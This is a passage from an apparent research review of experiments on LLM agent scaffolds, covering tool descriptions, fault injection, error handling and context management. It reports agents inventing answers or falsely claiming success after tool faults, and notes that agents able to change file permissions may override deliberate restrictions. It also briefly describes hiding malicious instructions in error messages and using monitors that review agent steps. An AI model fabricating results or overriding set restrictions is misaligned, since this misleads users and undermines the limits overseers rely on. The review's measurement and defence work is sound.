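| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 46% | 28% | 58% | 19% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% | 26% | 51% | 20% |
| ToolLLaMA-v2 | 38% | 19% | 55% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-Plus | 14% | 12% | 42% | 7% |

The last column can serve as a rough control, because changing a label such as "order_id" to "orderId" removes no information. GPT-4o-mini's arguments still deviated in 20 percent of runs. Much of that is probably ordinary variation between reruns. If all of it is, wrong types raised the deviation rate by about 29 points for GPT-4o-mini, not 49, and by only about 7 points for Qwen2.5-Plus.

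Missing details in the request reduced every model's performance the most, because the models often invented values for them. Better documentation can't supply a detail the user left out, but the scaffold can give the agent a way to ask the user or a tool to look it up. Xiong and colleagues found that agents sometimes used such tools to complete the task.

Wrong types also made the models send arguments that broke the tool's own rules. This happened in 20.5 to 24 percent of runs for all four models, while no other alteration caused it in more than 8 percent. The result is unusually consistent across the models, although all four are old. A scaffold can catch these errors by checking each argument's type before it runs the tool, as Xiong and colleagues recommend. This check would not catch a wrong value of the correct type, such as the wrong country.

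### Better descriptions and completed tasks

Hasan and colleagues also measured whether better descriptions help agents finish their work. They first scored the descriptions of 856 tools from 103 MCP servers and found at least one defect in 97.1 percent of them. More than half did not clearly state the tool's purpose, and nearly 90 percent did not mention its limitations. Descriptions from companies' official servers were no better than those from volunteers' servers.

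A language model then rewrote the tool descriptions for MCP-Universe, a benchmark of 231 tasks in areas such as financial analysis, navigation and web search. The new descriptions explained each tool's purpose, when to use it, its limitations and its arguments, and most included examples from real calls.

| Model | Success, original | Success, rewritten | Failures, rewritten ÷ original | Average steps |
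|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% | 29.4% | 0.86 | 5.2 → 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 19.9% | 26.0% | 0.92 | 7.8 → 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% | 25.3% | 0.99 | 7.3 → 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.6% | 21.2% | 0.93 | 9.5 → 7.0 |

The median gain was 5.85 points, and the median increase in steps was 67 percent. Success fell in 4 of the 24 combinations of model and task type. The gains look modest when expressed as failure-rate ratios because the agents still failed at least 70 percent of the tasks.

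The increase in steps is less certain than the headline figure suggests. For the first three models, Hasan and colleagues ran only the rewritten descriptions and took the results for the original descriptions from an earlier paper. They also used a different web search service from that paper, and GLM-4.5 could not run the software repository tasks with the new descriptions. Any of these differences could have affected the results.

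Qwen3-Next-80B is the only model that was run both ways. It completed 49 tasks instead of 36, a statistically significant gain, and took 26 percent fewer steps. This direct comparison therefore supports the gain in success but not the increase in steps. Qwen3-Next also received shorter descriptions, without examples or explanations of the arguments, to fit its context window. The longer text may have made the other models take more steps, but this experiment can't separate its effect from that of the other differences.

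Longer tool descriptions did not always help. On 40 finance tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded on 57.5 percent with the full descriptions and 67.5 percent with only the purpose and usage advice. The usage advice for the share price tool included a useful instruction to set the end date one day late, while the limitations section contained a confusing remark about a contradiction in the tool's behaviour. On navigation tasks, GPT-4.1 did best with the full descriptions.

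These differences between versions are small enough to be due to chance. Hasan and colleagues compared the full descriptions with the best-performing shorter version across five combinations of model and task type. Agents solved 15 of the 192 tasks only with the shorter version and 11 only with the full one. Outcomes therefore differed on 26 tasks, or 14 percent, about as often as between identical reruns in Liu and Han's programming experiment. If the shorter version does as well, there is little reason to prefer the longer one.

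### Valid calls and completed tasks

A strict schema states the rules for a tool's arguments, including which are required and which values they may take, in a form that software can check. In *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) compared tool documentation in ordinary prose, a strict schema, and the same schema with detailed messages about each invalid argument. They generated the prose and the schema from one specification so that both contained the same information. They tested Qwen2.5 0.5B, a tiny model by current standards, on eight software diagnosis tasks.

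| | Prose | Schema | Schema with detailed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid calls per run | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Valid but unproductive calls per run | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Tasks completed | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The schema reduced invalid calls by 31 percent, but unproductive calls rose and the model did not complete any task in any condition. Part of that rise may come from how the researchers counted calls. They counted a badly chosen call as invalid if it had a format error and as unproductive otherwise, so correcting the format can expose a poor choice that was already there. The detailed messages did not change either average.

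The model in this experiment never completed a task, so the results can't show whether schemas help a more capable model finish more work. They do show that the number of invalid calls is a poor substitute for the failure rate, because invalid calls fell sharply while the model still failed every task.

*The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence for this distinction in larger models. It tested models from 2025 on 108 long tasks involving real applications. Models with more errors during tool execution did not have significantly lower success rates. Li and colleagues suggest that error messages can help a model learn how a tool works. Calls to tools that do not exist seemed more harmful, and the leading models made few of them. For most models, runs with tool errors succeeded less often than runs without them, but difficult tasks could cause both the errors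 and the failures.

### Adding more tools

Every additional tool takes up context and gives the model another chance to choose wrongly. In *The Tool Decathlon*, each task comes with between 28 and 128 tools, about 70 on average, and the best model completed 38.6 percent of the tasks. The number of tools may not explain the low completion rate, because the tasks are also long and most involve several applications.

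Anand and Chattaraj made a more direct comparison by adding only the types of decoy relevant to each task in one condition and all six types in another. The success rates of the six commercial models differed by at most 2 points between the two conditions. The small models did far worse with all six types. Qwen3-8B's success rate was then 11 percent, 48 points lower than with no decoys, and Llama 3.1 8B's was 4 percent, 29 points lower. Since every added tool was designed to mislead, harmless extra tools might do less damage. The experiment also provides little evidence about agents with hundreds of tools.

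Scaffolds with large collections often search for relevant tools and give the model only a shortlist. Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, argue that the usual way of scoring such searches can be misleading. They compare the search's success rate with that of a random selection:

selectivity = log₂(observed success rate / random success rate)

A search succeeds if the shortlist contains at least one suitable tool. Suppose 10 of 100 tools are suitable and the shortlist has 30 places. A random shortlist would include a suitable tool about 98 percent of the time, so even a search that always succeeds has a selectivity of only about 0.03, where 0 means no better than chance. It also passes at least 20 unsuitable tools to the model.

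This argument depends on having several suitable tools. If only one of the 100 is suitable, a random shortlist of 30 includes it 30 percent of the time, and a good search is much more valuable. The formula also measures only the search, so researchers would have to run the agent with shortlists of different lengths to find out how many tasks fail because the shortlist is long.

Adding tools can also help one model and hurt another. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) tested agents that operate a desktop computer by looking at screenshots. Adding MCP tools raised the success rate of a reasoning model (one that works through a problem before acting) and lowered the success rate of a non-reasoning model. Both changes were larger than two standard errors.

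The tools could help with 230 of the 309 tasks, but the reasoning model used them in only 55 and the non-reasoning model in 32. The non-reasoning model made 97 calls to tools that did not exist, all in two tasks. It ended 33 percent of tasks by falsely claiming success, compared with 22 percent for the reasoning model. Even the reasoning model did worse with the added tools in the two kinds of work where it used them most. The paper counts a call as successful if it runs without an error, and treats whether it helped with the task as a separate question.

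### Separate tool calls or one program

With separate tool calls, every result passes through the model before it can choose the next call. An alternative is to let the model write a program that calls the tools itself. Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, describe how this works for a very large table of data:

1. The agent reads the user's request and loads only the tool definitions it needs.
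2. The model writes one program that opens the table, selects the relevant rows and calculates the statistics.
3. The scaffold runs the program in a separate environment, so the rows and intermediate results stay out of the model's context.
4. The model receives the final result and checks it against the request. If the program fails, the model gets the error details and writes a new version, up to a set number of attempts.

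Across ten MCP servers and several GPT models, this design used far fewer tokens and less time than separate calls. Those savings are not evidence that it completes more tasks. The model has to plan several steps before it sees any result, so a wrong assumption about the first tool's output can make every later step wrong. With separate calls, the model could notice the problem after the first result.

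Code execution also changes what a mistake or an attack can do, because a program can combine tools in ways nobody anticipated, whereas a schema limits each call to a few permitted arguments. Felendler and colleagues identify 16 classes of attack, including one that hides malicious instructions in an error message the model uses to rewrite its program. They recommend checking the code before it runs and isolating the environment.

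### Limits on time and steps

Most of the evidence about time and step limits comes from experiments on something else. Examples include the build that a 20-second limit cut off and the commands in Pi that never finished. Those two cases failed for opposite reasons, so the best time limit depends on the commands the task requires.

Step limits have a similar trade-off. In Hasan and colleagues' experiment, models passed at least 80 percent of the checks but still failed on a median of 17 of the 231 tasks, often because they reached the step limit. These near misses made up 7 percent of all tasks, more than the median gain from rewriting the descriptions. A higher limit might have turned some of them into successes. But for the tiny model in Sigdel and Baral's study, raising the limit from 3 steps to 12 only produced more invalid and unproductive calls.

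Some scaffolds respond to a stuck agent but let it continue, whereas OpenHands ends the run. The scaffold in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) detects repeated calls with the same arguments and reminds the model to reconsider its plan. This gives a capable model a chance to recover, but it uses up steps if the model ignores the reminder.

Limits can also change the apparent effect of other edits. If a new description makes an agent check its work more carefully, the agent may complete more tasks under a generous limit and fewer under a strict one. In Hasan and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1's average run grew from about 5 steps with the old descriptions to 8 with the new ones, so a limit of 8 steps would probably have interrupted many more runs with the new descriptions. Researchers who report a failure-rate ratio for a tool description should therefore also report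 the limits they used.

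## Experiments that make tools fail on purpose

Even a well-described tool sometimes times out or returns the wrong data. Fault injection tests how an agent handles these failures. Software between the agent and its tools replaces some of the tools' responses with errors or altered results. In these experiments, agents nearly always reacted to an error message, but they often accepted plausible wrong data and sometimes reported a false answer based on it. Changes to the scaffold reduced both problems, though they helped least when data was incomplete but looked normal.

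### How to inject a fault

*ReliabilityBench* (2026) defines a fault by its probability, its effect on the tool's response and whether a retry can succeed. For example, if the refund agent requests a list of the customer's charges, the injection software may return a timeout error or a list with one of the two charges missing. The fault may occur only once or recur on every later request.

Researchers also have to choose which tool call to corrupt. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) specify a tool and part of its arguments, then apply the fault to the first call that matches. ToolMaze, the benchmark introduced in *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), often offers several tools for the same step. It applies the fault to whichever tool the agent picks first, so the agent can't avoid it by luck.

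The right response to a fault depends on how long the fault lasts and whether there is another route to the goal. A retry can clear a transient fault, but a permanent one requires a different tool or source. Kaynar and colleagues built an alternative route into each of their tasks. A quarter of ToolMaze's tasks have no alternative, so the agent should stop if the fault is permanent.

Sometimes the agent never makes the targeted call, so the fault never fires. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) removed a tool in some trials, but in 29 percent of them the agent never tried to use it, so those were really clean runs. Where the fault did fire, 39.9 percent of trials ended as a clean run would, compared with 63.3 percent when nothing was wrong. Including the trials where it didn't would have raised the 39.9 percent to about 47 percent, assuming they matched the clean rate, and hidden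 more than a quarter of the drop.

Excluding trials in which the agent encounters no fault can also hide a different problem. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) set up faults in 450 runs, but the agent encountered none in 55 of them. Excluding those 55 raises the average loss in task score from 60 to 67 percent. In 17 of those runs, however, the agent gave a plausible answer without calling any tool.

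### Loud and quiet failures

A loud tool failure comes with an error message, such as "database is locked", while a quiet one returns a plausible but wrong result. In one of Kaynar and colleagues' runs, a truncated read returned only half of a table's rows, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

Kraishan compared the two on 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which simulates file systems, trading accounts, travel bookings and similar services. The six models were reasoning and non-reasoning versions from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Each fault occurred once, and later calls worked normally. Silent corruption changed a number by 20 to 60 percent, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field.

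Of 1,920 trials, 1,694 were usable, including 384 without a fault. Another model, which was not told whether there had been a fault, read what each agent wrote next and judged whether the agent treated the result as a problem. Its judgments matched a human's on 86 percent of the trials that both assessed. A trial counted as recovered if it ended in the same state as a separate clean run of the same model on the same task.

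| Fault | Usable trials | Treated as a problem | Recovered | Same tool called three or more times in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 384 | 26.8% | 63.3% | – |
| Timeout | 379 | 91.6% | 59.6% | 21.4% |
| Missing tool | 273 | 91.2% | 39.9% | 12.5% |
| Renamed parameter | 284 | 91.2% | 59.2% | 17.6% |
| Silent corruption | 374 | 58.8% | 60.4% | 22.2% |

Agents detected the three loud faults at almost the same rate, even though these faults call for different responses. Their detection rate for silent corruption was about 33 points lower. Some of the detections of corrupted data are probably false alarms, since agents also reported a problem in 26.8 percent of clean trials where the call had worked.

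Two clean runs ended in the same state in 63.3 percent of trials, so the first row is the baseline for the rest of the column. Only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery. It raised the share of trials that ended in a different state from 36.7 to 60.1 percent, a factor of 1.6.

This measure, which covers only the state of the simulated services, shows almost no harm from silent corruption. If an agent reads a wrong account balance and passes it on to the user, the account stays unchanged, so a risk model based only on end states would miss the harm.

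The reasoning models were no safer than their non-reasoning counterparts. They were 9.3 points less likely to treat the faulty result as a problem and 10.4 points more likely to change their next action. Recovery was about the same. The comparison covered only three pairs of models, so these results may not hold for reasoning models in general.

Kraishan also told one pair of models to check after every call whether the result was what they expected. The detection rate for corrupted data was 60.6 percent without this instruction and 59.6 percent with it. In ToolMaze, by contrast, a prompt that warned of tool failures and outlined how to recover raised success rates under quiet transient faults from 6.75 to 43.25 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 5.75 to 27.75 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. That warning was more specific. Wrong values in ToolMaze can also be impossible ones, such as a negative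 stock count, which can be much easier to recognise than a number that is off by 20 to 60 percent.

### When agents invent an answer

Kaynar and colleagues studied what agents report after a fault. The agents worked with real files, databases, a restricted command line and a local web server. The study used 30 tasks and nine types of fault, with 2,100 faulted runs across four models. Each run ended in a correct answer, a fabrication (a wrong or unsupported value stated as fact) or an honest failure, in which the agent said the data was unavailable or gave no result.

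| Model | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 failed at similar rates, but half of Haiku's failures were fabrications, compared with about a sixth of DeepSeek's.

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
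|---|---|---|---|
| Partial results | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Command ends with an error | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

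The type of fault explained 6.1 percent of the variance in fabrication, compared with 3.8 percent for the model. This result depends heavily on one type of fault, partial results. The other eight had fabrication rates between 6.1 and 16.4 percent, a narrower range than the range across models.

A second experiment gives better evidence that the content of a tool's response matters. Kaynar and colleagues kept the tool and the point of failure fixed and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2 percent of runs after a misleading partial result, 19.8 percent after an empty one and 16.0 percent after an explicit refusal. DeepSeek-V4's rate fell from 25 percent with partial data to zero with a refusal, while Llama-3.1-8B's fell only from 37 to 33 percent.

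The 38.3 percent fabrication rate for partial results is probably too low, because Kaynar and colleagues included runs where the data was not degraded. In 84 of the 307 runs where this fault fired, it changed nothing, for example because the result had only one row. The total also includes runs where the fault never fired. If every fabrication came from the runs with degraded data, the true rate would be about 56 percent.

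Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated an answer in 7.0 percent of runs, compared with 20.7 percent for those that retried at most once. Part of this difference comes from how the runs were grouped, because a partial result never fails visibly and so always falls in the low-retry group. When the tool refused access outright, agents fabricated answers in 11 to 15 percent of runs, however often they retried. The more direct evidence is that agents mostly accepted partial or malformed data the first time they got it, repeating the call at most once in 91 percent of those runs.

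Agents rarely recovered when they were denied access to a file, partly because the scaffold blocked them from changing the file's permissions. When Kaynar and colleagues lifted the block, DeepSeek-V4 answered correctly in 81.9 percent of these cases, up from 9.7 percent. But an agent that can change permissions may also override a restriction that someone set on purpose.

### The same error, delivered differently

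After a tool call fails, most scaffolds put the error text where the result would have gone and call the model again. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested whether it matters how the model receives that text. They ran 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters so that the same input always produced the same output. Any difference between two ways of delivering the error therefore came from the delivery, not random variation.

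After a tool call fails, an agent should repeat the call if the fault was temporary, correct it if the arguments were wrong, and stop and tell the user if it lacks permission. With the error in its usual place, Qwen3-8B never repeated the call after a temporary fault in 60 scenarios. Adding a sentence to tell the model that a retry should succeed raised the retry rate to 8 percent. Moving the error and this advice into the user's message and deleting the failed call from the history raised it to 100 percent.

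Deleting the failed call also made Llama models less likely to stop after permission errors, when stopping was correct. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95 percent of these errors in the usual format, but after only 2 percent when the scaffold deleted the call. When a third version kept the call and added the note after it as a new user message, the model stopped every time. In histories from real coding sessions, this third version raised the share of correct next actions by 34 points over the usual format, to 56 percent for one model and 58 percent for another.

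The gains were smaller on whole tasks. On ToolMaze's loud errors, the note raised the pass rate by 14.2 points for three small models and 10.5 points for two larger ones. ToolMaze counts stopping after a permanent fault as a pass. On Kraishan's 24 tasks, the note made no measurable difference.

Woo and colleagues' software had to classify each error by its wording. It attached the right advice to 29.8 percent of ToolMaze's loud errors, the wrong advice to 3.9 percent and none to the rest. When the scaffold had the exact type of fault, pass rates were another 17 to 19 points higher. A structured error that indicates whether the failure is temporary would provide that information.

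Advice to retry is safe for a lookup but not for a refund that may already have gone through. Woo and colleagues did not measure the side effects of repeated calls.

### From the fault to the harm

**Retry loops** waste time and money but don't usually lead to false answers. Kraishan's agents often returned to the same tool, but they sent an identical call three times in a row in fewer than 2 percent of faulted trials. In a small test with a coding agent, Woo and colleagues' note reduced the average number of requests to a service that refused access from 7.7 to 1 with Qwen3-8B, and from 3.8 to 1 with Qwen3-32B. The scaffold can also retry by itself. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) found that such retries raised the weakest agent's success rate after timeouts to 100 percent, from as low as 30 percent. When the data was outdated, the same agent succeeded in only 3 or 4 cases out of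 10 with every remedy they tried.

**Drift from the goal** can start with a reasonable-looking substitution. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) connected twelve models to live commercial services. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models searched for "used" ones in all 23 attempts because the documentation mentioned only "used or new", even though the service also accepted a code for certified cars. Listing every permitted value in the tool's schema reduced such substitutions from 23 of 179 calls to none of 176.

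**Wrong data carried forward** is harder to catch because nothing signals an error. In *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026), the scaffold learned simple rules from clean runs, such as that a price is always positive. If a result broke a rule, the scaffold added a warning and a list of other tools the agent could use. Across four models, this raised completion of ToolMaze tasks with faults that gave no error signal from 10.9 to 28.1 percent. The warning had no measurable effect without the list, so these agents seem to have needed help choosing what to do next more than help noticing the fault.

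The rules worked less well on faults modelled on real incidents. They flagged 83 percent of wrong values in structured fields but only 22 percent of errors in ordinary text, and completion did not improve. Agents carried the corrupted value forward in about a fifth of the runs where the researchers could trace it, and about two thirds of those runs still passed.

Catching **invented results** requires checking the final answer. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor (a stronger model that reviews the agent's steps after an error) and code that compares the final answer with the actual tool output. The code looks for the answer's main values in that output and recalculates sums and averages. If it finds a mismatch, the agent gets one chance to revise. The monitor reduced fabrication for all four models but had little effect on partial results, because when a tool returns only half the rows,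 a total computed from them still matches the output.

Kaynar and colleagues also found that fabrication rose from 17.3 to 25.6 percent when agents had to act without written reasoning. Telling the agents never to invent values helped when a tool returned an explicit error, but not when it returned partial results, which gave them no reason to think anything was missing.

This table gives several of these effects as ratios:

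| Scaffold measure | Outcome | Without | With | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error note in a new message, small models (Woo and colleagues) | Failed runs, loud errors | 74.5% | 60.3% | 0.81 |
| Error note in a new message, larger models (Woo and colleagues) | Failed runs, loud errors | 52.0% | 41.5% | 0.80 |
| Rule checks with a list of other tools (Panthi and Abdelfattah) | Failed runs, quiet errors | 89.1% | 71.9% | 0.81 |
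| Monitor (Kaynar and colleagues) | Fabrications, all faults | 17.3% | 10.8% | 0.62 |
| Monitor (Kaynar and colleagues) | Fabrications, partial results | 38.3% | 32.1% | 0.84 |
| Instruction not to invent values (Kaynar and colleagues) | Fabrications, all faults | 17.3% | 13.7% | 0.79 |

The three ratios near 0.8 for failed runs are probably a coincidence, since the faults, models and definitions of success differ.

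A larger model may not replace these measures. Across six open-weight models, Zhu and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in size was associated with 17.9 points more success when tools worked, but only 4.9 points more recovery from faults. Iannillo and colleagues compared a 20-billion-parameter model with a 120-billion-parameter one and detected no difference in the share of its normal score that each kept when tools failed, although a modest difference is still possible.

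### How realistic the faults are

Iannillo and colleagues based their mix of faults on 57,240 discussions of problems and code changes in 1,774 public repositories of MCP tools. About 91 percent of the reported failures were permanent, 71 percent came with an explicit error and 19 percent returned wrong content. These figures don't measure how often calls fail. People are more likely to report a fault that keeps recurring, and they can't report a silent failure they never noticed, so the real share of silent failures may be higher.

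Simulated tools also miss some failures that produce no error. Li and colleagues found a people-search service that returned 28,417 results for the job level "vp" and none for "vice_president", without an error either time. A simulator that follows the documentation would not reproduce this, because the documentation doesn't mention it. Across 27 vendors, invalid values produced an error in all 111 cases where the schema stated the rule in machine-readable form. Where only the prose description stated the rule, 44 of 61 invalid values failed without an error. In 41 percent of the 94 agent runs that ended with an empty result, the agent wrongly reported that nothing existed, and in 12 percent it invented a figure. The researchers have ties to the company whose platform they used to reach the vendors.

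Incomplete data, the fault that led to the most fabrication, seems to be common in practice. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) examined 15 real scientific tools and found that missing data or fields were the most frequent type of quiet failure. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) reviewed eight weeks of incidents in one deployed agent system. The system's thousands of tests had not prevented any of the new types of incident, and the best detector was a person reading the output.

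The scaffold itself can cause faults. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) compared the commands models wrote with those computers ran. In production records, the software between the model and the computer had altered 10.0 percent of the commands exposed to this problem, often without any error. All ten scaffolds tested altered at least one command. In 306 cases, the alteration made a valid command fail, and the agent received a message that attributed the failure to its own text.

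### The frequencies a risk estimate needs

An injection experiment measures how often an agent fails once a fault has occurred. A risk estimate also needs the probability that a task meets a fault. If each call fails independently with probability q, the probability of at least one fault in n calls is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 0.8 percent of calls fail independently, a task with 10 calls has about an 8 percent chance of at least one fault, and a task with 30 calls has about a 21 percent chance. Real faults often cluster, because a service that is down fails on every call, so these estimates are too high for clustered faults with the same average rate.

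The number of calls also depends on the scaffold. In Iannillo and colleagues' experiment, agents met an average of 8.6 faults per run in a scaffold that plans in rounds, compared with 2.3 in LangChain and 1.8 in OpenAI's Agents SDK. Some of the apparent differences in fault tolerance between scaffolds may therefore be due to how many faults the agents met.

Published rates of visible errors vary widely. *EmailBench* (2026) recorded 4 failures in 1,170 calls by Claude Sonnet 4.5, or 0.3 percent. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), error rates ranged from 2.3 percent of calls for GPT-5.4 to 12 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates include errors in code that the agents wrote themselves, and the agents recovered from most of these errors. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) found similar error rates in successful and failed tasks, so visible errors alone are a poor predictor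 of failure.

Quiet failures are harder to count. Panthi and Abdelfattah ran their detection rules on 53,078 recorded responses from public tools and flagged 0.80 percent. The true rate could be lower, because some flags may be false alarms, or higher, because the rules had missed more than half of the faults modelled on real incidents.

With such rates, the extra harm from one type of fault is

share of tasks that meet it × (harm rate with the fault − harm rate without it)

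Suppose a tool returns a partial result in 5 percent of tasks, and agents fabricate in 38 percent of those tasks and 5 percent of the rest. The partial results then add about 1.7 fabrications per 100 tasks (0.05 × 33). A monitor that lowers the 38 percent to 32 would prevent only 0.3 of them, and false alarms could cancel a benefit that small. In Panthi and Abdelfattah's test on 114 pairs of runs without faults, the warnings turned five failures into successes and five successes into failures. Under the least favourable assumptions their data allow, the warnings would help overall only if about a third of tasks had a fault.

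## Experiments on what the scaffold keeps, shortens or stores

When tool outputs fill the context window, the scaffold has to remove or shorten something. The method it uses affects pass rates a lot when the window is small, but usually only slightly when it is large. Shortening the history can also delete a user's instructions, which pass rates seldom reflect.

### When the window fills

Take an agent with a 200,000-token window, of which the system prompt, tool descriptions and task occupy 8,000 tokens. Each step adds 4,000 tokens of tool output and 800 tokens of the model's own reasoning and tool calls. This is a realistic mix: Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, found that tool outputs made up about 84 percent of an average step in SWE-Agent. After 40 steps, the context holds

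8,000 + 40 × 4,800 = 200,000 tokens

and something has to go before step 41. A window of one million tokens would last 206 steps.

A long history costs money well before it fills the window, because the scaffold resends it to the model at every step. Over the 40 steps, the model processes about 4.1 million tokens in total. Keeping only the ten latest tool outputs would cut that by 43 percent, to about 2.3 million.

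### Five ways to make room

- **Truncation** deletes the oldest steps and keeps the system prompt and the latest steps. The agent loses its record of what it has already tried, along with any instructions the user gave in the deleted part.
- **Hiding old outputs** keeps all the reasoning and tool calls but replaces each output older than, say, ten steps with a short placeholder. The example agent's context is then about 80,000 tokens after 40 steps, and the window lasts 190 steps. The agent can see that it read a file but not what the file contained, so it may have to read it again.
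- **Summarising** asks a model to condense the older steps. In the version Lindenbauer and colleagues tested, the scaffold waits until 31 steps have accumulated, summarises the first 21 together with any earlier summary, and keeps the last ten unchanged. With a 2,000-token summary, the example agent's context would stay below about 160,000 tokens however long the task takes. Anything the summary omits is gone, and later summaries build on the omission.
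- **Notes and files** store the full text outside the context and leave a short reference to it. Nothing is lost in principle, but the agent has to realise that it needs the stored text and look it up.
- **Sub-agents** start with an empty context and a description of one part of the work. Ten steps of searching, or 48,000 tokens in the example, might come back as a 1,000-token report. The sub-agent lacks any instruction that the main agent didn't pass on, and the main agent sees only what the report includes.

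Scaffolds can combine these methods. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* gives a staged version as an algorithm, which runs after every step:

1. Always keep the system prompt, the task and the most recent steps, up to 30 percent of the window.
2. If the context exceeds 60 percent of the window, move long tool outputs from the middle of the history to a file, and leave a placeholder with a number for each.
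3. If the context still exceeds 85 percent, summarise the oldest steps in the middle.
4. If the model requests a stored output by its number, put it back.

The example agent would pass the 60 percent mark at step 24, with 123,200 tokens. Moving the outputs of its first 12 steps to a file would cut the context to about 75,000 tokens without a summary.

### Small and large windows

The same study compared this staged method with hiding alone, hiding plus a tool for recalling outputs, summarising alone, and no context management. Four open-weight models attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified once under each condition, at four window sizes. Without context management, a run ended with an error when the history outgrew the window. The table shows the published results averaged over the four models, and the third column is also averaged over the four methods.

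| Window | Pass rate, no management | Pass rate, managed | Failures, none ÷ managed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 10.0% | 45.6% | 1.66 |
| 64,000 tokens | 34.3% | 50.2% | 1.32 |
| 96,000 tokens | 45.2% | 50.7% | 1.11 |
| 128,000 tokens | 48.1% | 50.8% | 1.06 |

With context management, agents did nearly as well in a 64,000-token window as in one twice that size. Most of the benefit came from letting agents continue when they would otherwise have overflowed the window. No managed run overflowed, but 78.7 percent of unmanaged runs did in the smallest window and 8.7 percent did in the largest. The pattern was similar but weaker on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the gap shrank from 9.5 points to 2.8.

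With the largest context window, other parts of the scaffold could matter more. Mistral-Medium-3.5 passed 68.6 percent of the SWE-bench tasks with a full set of tools and 45.4 percent with only a command line, so it failed 1.7 times as often without the extra tools. But Nemotron-3 550B scored 3.6 percentage points higher with only the command line.

Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, found the same dependence on window size with a different method. The study tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The scaffold began to shorten tool outputs once the context reached half the window. It kept the four newest outputs whole and only the beginning and end of older ones, halving the permitted length each time an output's age doubled.

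| Window | Solved, full history | Solved, shortened history |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 tokens | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 tokens | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 tokens | 102 | 101 |

In the smallest window, the failure rate fell from 74.6 to 57.4 percent, a ratio of 0.77. Three other models each solved 9 to 31 more tasks there. These gains can't be attributed to context management alone, because the new version also warned agents that were repeating themselves and corrected some faulty commands. Lewis ran each task once per condition, but chance is unlikely to explain the drop in the failure rate, because 34 tasks passed only with the new version and 5 only with the old one.

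Both experiments used a control that stops when the context window is full. The large ratios therefore show how much worse an agent does with no context management in a small window. Most commercial scaffolds already shorten the history automatically. Mini-SWE-Agent does not, but in the experiment by Liu and Han, its pass rates differed from Claude Code's by about as much as pass rates vary between reruns.

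### Hiding or summarising

Lindenbauer and colleagues compared hiding and summarising with keeping the full history in SWE-Agent, again on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Agents could take up to 250 steps.

| Model (window in tokens) | Pass rate: full, hidden, summarised | Cost per task: full, hidden, summarised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (122,000) | 17.0%, 15.0%, 16.0% | $1.12, $0.55, $0.50 |
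| Qwen3-32B with reasoning (122,000) | 23.0%, 24.6%, 24.8% | $0.51, $0.46, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B (256,000) | 53.4%, 54.8%, 53.8% | $1.29, $0.61, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (1 million) | 32.8%, 35.6%, 36.0% | $0.41, $0.18, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning (1 million) | 40.4%, 36.4%, 31.4% | $0.56, $0.24, $0.25 |

Hiding old outputs roughly halved the cost in four of the five rows and did about as well as the more complicated summaries. Only Gemini with reasoning had a significantly lower pass rate with either method than with the full history, and it failed 1.15 times as often with summaries. These are 2025 models, but the choice of method also made little difference in the newer study of four models. Its four methods had average pass rates within 2 points of one another at every window size, and the staged method had the lowest average cost.

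### Short contexts and current models

Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, tested whether stronger models need their large context windows. They limited the context of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to between 8,000 and 48,000 tokens on six benchmarks of long tasks. When the context reached about three quarters of the limit, the model wrote a summary and restarted with the original task and that summary. Accuracy changed by −3.7 to +5.6 points for Claude and −3.3 to +4.4 points for GPT, compared with keeping the full history. The estimated cost fell by a factor of 2.2 to 8.8.

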